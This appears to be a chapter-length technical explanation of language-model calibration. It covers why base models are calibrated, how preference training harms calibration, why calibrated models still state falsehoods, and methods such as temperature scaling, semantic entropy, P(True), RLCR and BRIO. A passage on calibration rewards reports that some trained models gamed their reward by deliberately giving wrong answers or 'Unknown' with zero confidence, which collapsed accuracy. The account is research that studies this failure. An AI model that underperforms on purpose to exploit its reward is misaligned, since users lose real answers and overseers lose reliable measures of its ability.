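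Nakkiran and colleagues consider a family of such adjustments. Each is defined by a function $\tau$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level $c$. The adjustment multiplies the probability of each output in the largest class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales. They prove that a model is perfectly $B$-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its average loss on them. A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

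The reason is visible in the slope of the loss as one begins to apply an adjustment. With $a$ equal to 1 if the most common answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the slope is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - a)\bigr].$$

In a calibrated model, $c - a$ averages zero at every confidence level, so the slope is zero whatever $\tau$ is. The loss curves upwards as the adjustment grows, so if the slope is zero at the start, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss. If the model is overconfident at some level, $c - a$ is positive on average there, and a small negative $\tau$ at that level lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument for their minimal form of calibration, but they rescaled the probabilities of all texts above a single threshold.

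### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem doesn't establish whether real models are calibrated, which depends on whether training has already found these improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues adopt an assumption that Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, that training a base model makes every reduction in loss that is easy for the model to learn. This is fairly plausible, since it requires only that no simple correction would improve the model, not that the model is the best possible one.

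It is less obvious that the adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. Let $g_i$ be the chance that the finished output will fall in the largest class, given the text up to and including token $z_i$. The adjusted token probabilities are then

$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

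The opening token "Paris" almost always leads to a "Paris" answer, so its weight is multiplied by the example's factor of 0.64. "Rome" keeps its full weight. "The" could begin a sentence naming either city, and if 70% of such sentences end in "Paris", its weight is multiplied by 0.75.

The only new information in this formula is the probability that the model will end up giving its most common answer, both at the start and after each token. Computing the adjustment doesn't require information about whether that answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjustment from these probabilities, but training won't necessarily find such a circuit.

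| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment in the family lowers its loss | Proved |
| Training a base model removes gains that are easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can foresee its own distribution of answers | Conjectured, with a proof that they are then easy to compute |
| Base models that can foresee their distribution of answers are calibrated | Supported by experiments |

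The argument also requires test questions that resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA. Its questions are about common misconceptions, and the usual answer in human writing is often wrong.

### Tests on base models

The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models after reinforcement learning or preference training, which don't use the logarithmic score. Nor does it for models that reason step by step, because on a hard mathematics problem, for example, a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the working.

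Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

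Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. A model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also differ more from one another in meaning. The exception was the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which had a high calibration error when it answered grade-school problems in full sentences.

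This differs from earlier results on multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They found that calibration improved with size and when the prompt included a few examples, as all of Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts did. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. The model could then answer with a single token, which removed the problem of multiple phrasings.

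Kadavath and colleagues also showed that calibration depended heavily on the question format. When they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the largest model chose this option too rarely. The ordinary format only requires a model to compare the listed options, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, though it was overconfident at the extremes.

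Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration in mathematics, as predicted, but it made base models *underconfident*. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 attempts reach the right answer, and the other 30 are scattered over many different wrong ones. The right answer is still the most common, but its semantic confidence, the share of attempts that agree on it, is only 0.4. If most questions follow this pattern, the most common answer is almost always right, and the confidence is far too low. This is less dangerous than overconfidence, but the confidence no longer matches the chance of being right.

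Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a model's calibration without knowing the correct answers. They sampled 50 answers to each grade-school problem from five Qwen2.5 base models, in all three styles. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to each model, to produce the model's final answers directly from the question. For the step-by-step style, the adapter had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning. On 2,000 problems held out from training, they measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers.

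Models whose answers were easy to predict in this way were also well calibrated, which fits the theory. But there were only 15 combinations of model and style, all on one dataset. The combinations with large prediction errors were the step-by-step cases and the smallest model's sentences, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The evidence would be stronger if the probe's errors also distinguished well calibrated models from badly calibrated ones that answer in the same style.

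Other neural networks are less consistently calibrated, and image classifiers range from well calibrated to severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers often train past that point to improve accuracy. The Estonian translation system in the previous section may be a similar case, since its probabilities became less informative as training went on.

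### What post-training changes

Many of the instruction-tuned models in these tests were miscalibrated. Most of those were overconfident, meaning that their sampled answers agreed with each other more often than they were right. Step-by-step reasoning on grade-school mathematics was an exception, where the tuned models were underconfident. An overconfident model's calibration error can't be larger than its error rate, because the worst case is a model that always gives the same answer to a question. A very accurate model therefore has a low calibration error however overconfident it is.

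To separate the effects of the post-training stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This would be expected if calibration comes from the logarithmic score, which supervised fine-tuning keeps and DPO abandons. But the comparison covers only one model family and one DPO recipe, and the theory allows for preference training that does not harm calibration.

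Researchers had seen the effect years earlier in multiple-choice tests. A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated. Reinforcement learning made it much less so but hardly changed its average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions.

Kadavath and colleagues found that this damage was partly reversible. Their models looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so the training seems mainly to have made them too extreme. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature change couldn't correct.

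More recent models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the fixed format that marks text as the user's or the model's. The table gives the ECE over the probabilities of all four options.

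| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning accounts for most of the increase, 0.13 on average, and the template adds another 0.03. In every family, the smaller tuned model is worse calibrated than the larger one.

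Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template matters because models are too confident in whatever it marks as their own. They gave the tuned models a question with an answer already filled in and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The template presented the same answer either as the model's or as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's, by 16 percentage points on average when measured by the probability of the word "true", and by 27 points when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high".

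They also cite two explanations from earlier work for why tuning itself harms calibration. The reward models used in reinforcement learning tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. Preference training can also concentrate probability on the preferred response, leaving less for alternatives that may be right. Both problems are avoidable, and some researchers now include calibration in the reward.

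### Supervised fine-tuning can still change confidence scores

The supervised version of Mistral-7B is better calibrated, but supervised fine-tuning may still harm other kinds of confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models, ranging in size from BART to Qwen2.5 14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, question answering and grade-school mathematics. It tracked 12 confidence scores, none of which was semantic confidence. They included average token probability and the variation among outputs when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

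The paper measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, although it uses the word "calibration". Its metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are discarded first. A score of 1 means the order is perfect, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse than random.

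The paper reports that this ratio got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. It concludes that users can't predict which way a score will move. But some of this near-even split may come from how the scores were set up. For BART on translation, the ratio rose by 0.209 for average token probability and fell by 0.208 for average token entropy. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so we'd expect opposite changes like these if nobody had reversed its sign. The same improvement would then count once as better and once as worse.

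Average token probability doesn't have this problem. Its ratio improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics, so whether it improves seems to depend heavily on the task. Some of the "before" figures mean little, because an untuned model may not attempt the task. When *Confident in a Confidence Score* used the model after one pass through the training data as the baseline, only two of the declines were statistically significant.

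Fine-tuning also raised average token probabilities whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 on question answering, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the test items, and the reverse happened on 12%. One likely cause is that outputs resembling the fine-tuning data become more probable even when they are wrong. The paper found a small but statistically significant link between confidence and similarity to the training data in question answering and mathematics. It also reports that scores measuring agreement between samples drifted towards underconfidence, but the example it analysed was a measure of variance, so the question about signs applies there too.

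### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

Calibration doesn't prevent errors. If a calibrated model has a semantic confidence of 0.3 on a group of questions, its most common answer is wrong on about 70% of them, and it still gives an answer unless something makes it decline. A model with no information about people's birthdays would be perfectly calibrated if it spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, but almost every birthday it stated would be false.

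Kalai and Vempala, who proved that calibrated models must state some falsehoods, define calibration over the factual claims in text that a model writes without a prompt. A model is calibrated if the claims it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text. They use claims because calibration over tokens is too weak. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated over tokens but wrote mostly gibberish.

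The proof relies on an estimate associated with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of facts in new text that never appeared in the training data is close to the share of training facts that appeared exactly once. Suppose that share is 20%, as in the earlier birthday example. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would be miscalibrated, because it would give all of its probability to facts that make up only 80% of real text. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to claims it has never seen. With arbitrary facts like birthdays, the training data provides no way to tell which unseen claims are true. Far more of them are false, so the false ones receive nearly all of that 20%.

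In its simplest form, the result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large training set and a type of claim that can be wrong in many ways. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors and that all unseen claims are equally plausible. A version with weaker assumptions is useful only if the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts by much more than the number of training documents, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that it becomes vacuous when the training set is too large.

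The bound doesn't apply to every kind of error. Book titles and article references usually appear many times in the training data, and arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about summarization and translation, where a system could check each output against the source text and discard any that add something. The bound therefore doesn't apply to training a summarization model to be consistent with its source.

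Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare writing an answer with the seemingly easier task of recognising a valid one. Imagine a test made up half of valid outputs and half of random errors, in which we accept an output if the model's probability for it is above a set threshold. They prove that

$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} - \frac{|\text{valid}|}{|\text{errors}|} - \delta,$$

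where $\delta$ is the miscalibration at that threshold. For birthdays that never appear in the training data, a model can do little better than guess on the test. Its error rate there is close to 50%, so its error rate when writing is close to 100%.

This also covers mistakes that come from a poor model rather than missing facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word as it reasons, reliably gives the correct answer, 1. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore remove an error even though it often breaks calibration.

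These results don't make falsehoods inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never state a falsehood if it answered only from a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Its outputs wouldn't match the frequencies of human text, so it wouldn't be calibrated in the sense the proofs use. But it could still be calibrated about correctness, which is what a user cares about.

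*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models go on guessing because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. A model needs accurate confidence to follow this rule, and an overconfident model would answer questions it should decline.

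## Which methods turn output probabilities into a chance of being correct?

The easiest way to correct an overconfident model is to adjust its output probabilities without changing the model. This helps when the probabilities are all too high, but not when a wrong answer has a higher probability than a right one. Other methods add information, either by sampling more answers or by asking the model to judge the one it gave. Developers can also retrain the model to state a confidence that matches how often it is correct, which has greatly reduced calibration error on familiar questions but helped less on unfamiliar ones. Most of these methods produce a confidence that is separate from the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

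### Rescaling after training

Temperature scaling takes the model's scores for the possible answers and divides them all by a constant $T$ before the softmax. In the form that Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, use, the resulting probability of option $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_m/T}},$$

where $s_i$ is that option's score and the sum runs over all the options. This is the same operation as changing the temperature when sampling, but here it only affects the confidence the system reports. To choose $T$, developers take questions with known answers and find the value that gives the best logarithmic score.

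The method divides the log-odds by $T$ when there are two options or a single confidence $p$. At $T = 2$, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the new confidence is 0.75. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever $T$ is, even if only 40% of such answers are right. Beta calibration is more flexible. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use it in the form

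$$\tilde{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \ln p - b \ln(1-p) + c\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted to labelled examples, with $a$ and $b$ not negative. Setting $a = b = 1/T$ and $c = 0$ gives temperature scaling again. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and 0.5 becomes 0.41, while 0.1 barely moves. That would suit a model that is overconfident only about its more confident answers.

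Neither correction changes the ranking. The slope of the expression inside $\sigma$ is $a/p + b/(1-p)$, which is positive unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so a higher confidence going in always means a higher confidence coming out. Suppose a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and a right one has 0.8. At $T = 2$ they become 0.75 and 0.67, and the wrong answer is still ahead. The AUROC therefore stays the same. (With three or more options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question, but it can reorder the top confidences of different questions.)

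In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to questions that models had answered wrongly. It didn't help, because changing the temperature can't make the right answer more probable than the wrong one, and because different questions needed different corrections.

A well-fitted correction also doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. Brom and Weigang studied typed decision models, which choose among options supplied by the caller and return a probability for each. A company might let such a model act alone only when its confidence is above a threshold that gave 95% accuracy on a calibration set. Thresholds chosen this way missed their target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test, which allows for chance variation in the calibration set, met the target in all 190.

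A correction can improve the ranking of answers only if it uses information beyond the confidence. Elahi and colleagues take an answer's log-probability after the question and subtract its log-probability after a content-free prompt, then apply beta calibration. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 after the question and 0.5 after the content-free prompt, it scores 0.18, while "Canberra", with 0.3 and 0.001, scores 5.7. The subtraction removes some of the advantage of common wording. However, a question about Australia also makes "Sydney" more likely, so the score can still favour an answer that is merely associated with the topic.

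### Grouping samples by meaning

Sampling several answers gives information that a single probability lacks. The semantic confidence in the previous section was the share of samples in the largest class of meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses the shares of all the classes:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k \pi_x(k) \ln \pi_x(k).$$

It is zero if every sample means the same thing and rises as the samples spread over more meanings. Here are two invented sets of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital.

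| Sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (4), "It's Canberra" (3), "The capital is Canberra" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| "Canberra" (4), "Sydney" (3), "Melbourne" (3) | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The wording varies equally in both sets, but only the second shows doubt about the answer. Semantic entropy can also distinguish cases with the same semantic confidence. If seven of ten samples agree and the other three share one different answer, the entropy is 0.61. If those three each give a different answer, it is 0.94. To turn either number into a chance of being correct, a user still has to fit a map from entropy to accuracy on labelled questions.

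The main drawback is the number of samples needed. If a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 35% of cases, making the model look completely certain. Nakkiran and colleagues used 50 samples per question, which is practical for short answers but takes a lot of compute for a model that reasons over thousands of tokens each time. A second program then has to decide which answers match. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, although comparing each new answer with one member of each group of matching answers takes far fewer checks. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time, the semantic entropy is zero, so even unlimited sampling wouldn't expose the mistake.

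### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues tried a check that takes less compute, usually called P(True). The model receives the question with its own proposed answer and classifies the answer as true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token "True". If "True" has a probability of 0.56 and "False" has 0.24, with the rest on other tokens, rescaling these two to sum to 1 gives "True" a probability of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70.

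P(True) puts the whole judgment in one token, however long the answer is, so alternative phrasings no longer split the probability. It needs only one more short pass through the model. But the same model writes and judges the answer, so whatever led it to write "Sydney" may also lead it to call "Sydney" true. Models also tend to trust answers marked as their own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment with the chat template showed. Such a bias is easy to correct by rescaling if it is the same for every question, but hard if it varies. P(True) also requires token probabilities, which the newest commercial models no longer provide.

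### Rewarding an honest confidence

Instead of reading confidence off a finished model, developers can train the model to state it. The difficulty is to do so without spoiling the answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and then writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

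$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

The first term rewards correctness and the second is a Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

That second property is easy to lose. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards encourage this and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several of them. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success. A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence earns about 0 under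 every reward. The last column gives the accuracy on the hardest questions in a dataset described below.

| Reward | Honest attempt at 30% | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.09 | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | −0.12 | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0.0% |

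When an honest attempt has a negative expected reward, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up, and accuracy collapsed only in the rows where this was the case. With the doubled penalty, giving up is worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 50%. This penalty lowered accuracy much less on easy questions, where accuracy was 53%, compared with 63% when the reward was based on correctness only. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

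Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model in two separate runs, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions could not be answered from the text. Tan and colleagues used a similar dataset. Damani and colleagues then tested both trained models on other kinds of datasets. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, later repeated the mathematics comparison on Qwen3-8B and added a method of their own. In the table, "unseen" means datasets unlike the training data, such as trivia for a model trained on mathematics.

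| Study and training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, unseen | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
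| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on familiar data and cut expected calibration error (ECE) by half or more. On unseen datasets it also roughly halved ECE, but the error stayed above 0.2, which is still poor. Damani and colleagues found that on these datasets the model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

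Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis reached 0.09. A second full-sized model, trained to predict whether the first model's answer was right, had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions, almost as good as RLCR with the analysis.

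The same experiment tested the average probability of the answer's tokens in the correctness-only model. On HotpotQA this ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, but its ECE was poor, at 0.36. Rescaling could therefore have made it useful there. On mathematics its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The model has usually reached its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

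### The successors to RLCR

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes the two goals interfere. They prove that when a model is overconfident, and its confidence is at least somewhat higher on right answers, the training step that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. This is consistent with the RLCR proof, which concerns the best possible model rather than how training reaches it.

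DCPO rewards the answer tokens for correctness and separately rewards the confidence tokens for calibration. The confidence target combines the outcome of that attempt with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the question. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 after DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 after RLCR. The model trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 60.4%, but this fell to 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, so much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from the answer format.

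Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it penalises absolute rather than squared error. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, a model that is right on 70% of attempts maximises its expected reward by reporting about 85% confidence. DCPO's good results suggest that this distortion was small in practice, but it could matter more with longer training.

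RL-ARC keeps RLCR's reward and has the model state a second confidence during its reasoning. It adds a penalty for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and for high confidence during the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Its clearest gain was in ECE on unseen datasets. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, however, AUROC on those datasets was only 0.54 for both RL-ARC and RLCR. The model had learned to be less confident overall, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

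All these methods train a confidence number that the model writes as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in such training the model learns only from confidence values it already produces. If the model never writes "30%", no reward can reinforce that value. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that stated confidences clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers. Averaging over the digit probabilities instead of sampling one number raised the correctness-only model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining.

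CREDO is close to a trained version of P(True). It reserves two tokens, $H$ and $L$, and its confidence is the probability of $H$ divided by the combined probability of both. This value varies smoothly, so training can reduce its squared error directly rather than through a reward. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differed most from the confidence. On mathematics, the most confident half of its answers were 98.6% correct, compared with 95.2% for RLCR, although part of that lead comes from CREDO's better overall accuracy. When trained on code and tested on mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

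### Changing the output probabilities themselves

Reinforcement learning can also calibrate output probabilities directly if the answer is one of a few options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for this. The model picks option $a$ with probability $p_a$ and receives $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Because $p_a \nabla \ln p_a = \nabla p_a$, the average training step is

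$$\sum_a p_a (c_a - p_a)\, \nabla \ln p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\, \nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, \nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2.$$

On average, training with the reward lowers the Brier score of the option probabilities. If the right option is known for every training example, minimising the Brier score directly does the same with less noise. The reward is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right.

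Output probabilities are harder to turn into a chance of being correct when the output is free text. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observes that training on correctness alone also makes the tokens of wrong outputs more probable. *C²GSPG* (2025) adjusts the training according to the model's token-based confidence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this raised the AUROC of that confidence from 0.749 to 0.815, but its ECE fell only from 0.248 to 0.230 and accuracy dropped by almost three points. The method therefore improved the ranking but left most of the calibration error, whereas rescaling reduces that error without improving the ranking.

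Qiu and colleagues' method, SoftEdit, edits a model's output probabilities for one question at a time. It takes a question, several plausible answers and the share of people who gave each answer. It then learns a small change to the model's final layer that makes the probabilities of the answers' first tokens match those shares, while also training the model to complete each answer. SoftEdit stores the change and applies it only when a new question is close enough to the edited one.

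The editing method was tested on 8,326 commonsense questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly. On a scale where 1 means the model's probabilities perfectly match the share of people giving each answer, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.95 on the edited questions and to 0.72 on rephrased versions. It reached only 0.47 on related questions where people's answers differed. The target is human opinion rather than truth, so if six in ten people name the wrong capital, a perfect edit gives that capital a probability of 0.6. Because each edit requires known answers, the method can't estimate the chance of being right on an unrelated new question.

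Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, leaves the model unchanged and uses the probabilities of its phrases to infer the situation they describe. In Dixon's medical example, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15. Both mean that the patient needs urgent care, so the urgent state has a total probability of 0.60. Routine follow-up has 0.25, insufficient information 0.10 and everything else 0.05. A map fitted on other cases might then convert these figures to 0.51 for urgent, 0.48 for routine and 0.01 for insufficient information. Rewording the prompt may shift probability between the two urgent phrases, but their total can stay at 0.60.

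In tests on two models, using financial text and simulations with known true probabilities, this method worked better than the models' stated confidence. The results held up under most paraphrasing, but the order of the evidence affected them. The method needs a fixed list of possible states and a trustworthy reference to fit the map, so it suits diagnosis better than essay writing.

### Does a separate confidence leave the fluency bias in place?

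The methods differ in whether they affect the probabilities from which the model writes.

| Method | Result | Effect on the probabilities used for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, beta calibration | Rescaled confidence | None, if applied only to the reported number |
| Semantic entropy, P(True), Dixon's map | Separate confidence | None |
| RLCR, DCPO, RL-ARC, CREDO | Separate confidence | Favours correct answers, with no calibration target for the probability of the text |
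| C²GSPG, the option reward | Calibrated token or option probabilities | Direct |
| SoftEdit | Answer probabilities that match human shares | Direct, near edited questions |

Methods that add a separate confidence score but leave the model unchanged still let it give higher probability to fluent or common wording. If "Sydney" is the most probable output, a P(True) score of 0.1 shows the user that the answer is probably wrong, but the model still writes "Sydney". This is less of a problem for the RLCR family, whose correctness reward makes right answers more likely. But that reward depends on the final answer, so it does not train the probability of a particular wording to match the chance that it is correct.

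A warning can still be enough if the user can decline to act on a doubtful answer. A separate confidence score can also help choose which answer the user sees. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. This worked better than an ordinary majority vote or weighting the votes by the text's probability. The stated confidence evidently contained information about correctness that the text's probability lacked.

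Such a vote can only choose among answers the model has already produced, and every extra sample costs money. Summaries are also hard to vote on, since no two will be the same and each may contain a different mistake. Training has to change the model's sequence probabilities for it to write a better summary at the first attempt.

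## How is a model trained to rank its outputs by a quality metric?

In sequence likelihood calibration, developers have the model generate several candidate outputs for each training input, score them with a quality metric, and continue training so that better candidates get higher sequence probabilities than worse ones. In summarization, this raised the quality scores and stopped wide beam search from making the output worse. Preference training for chat models uses closely related losses, with human judgments as the metric, but the resulting models often fail to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one.

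### BRIO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, first tested BART, a text model fine-tuned to summarise news articles. They generated several summaries of each article and scored them with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written reference. They then compared each article's best summary with its worst. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words on a scale from 0 to 100, the best averaged 54 and the worst 33. Yet BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

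They blame the single reference used in ordinary training, which gives the model no information about which of two imperfect summaries is better. BRIO therefore adds a loss that compares the model's own candidates. Let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the candidates in order from best to worst by ROUGE, and let $f(S)$ be a candidate's log-probability divided by a power of its length. The added loss is

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr).$$

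A pair adds nothing to the ranking loss once the better candidate leads by at least $(j-i)\lambda$, so candidates further apart in the ranking need a larger gap. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\gamma$ times the ranking loss. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but no longer write them. With $\gamma = 100$, the best weight tested, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 47.8, and the model ranked the better summary higher 79.6% of the time.

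The training also stopped the model from reproducing a flaw in the dataset. Some reference summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. Ordinary training had taught BART that the phrase was fairly common, and BART included it in 96 of its test summaries. BRIO never included it, probably because candidates with the phrase scored badly.

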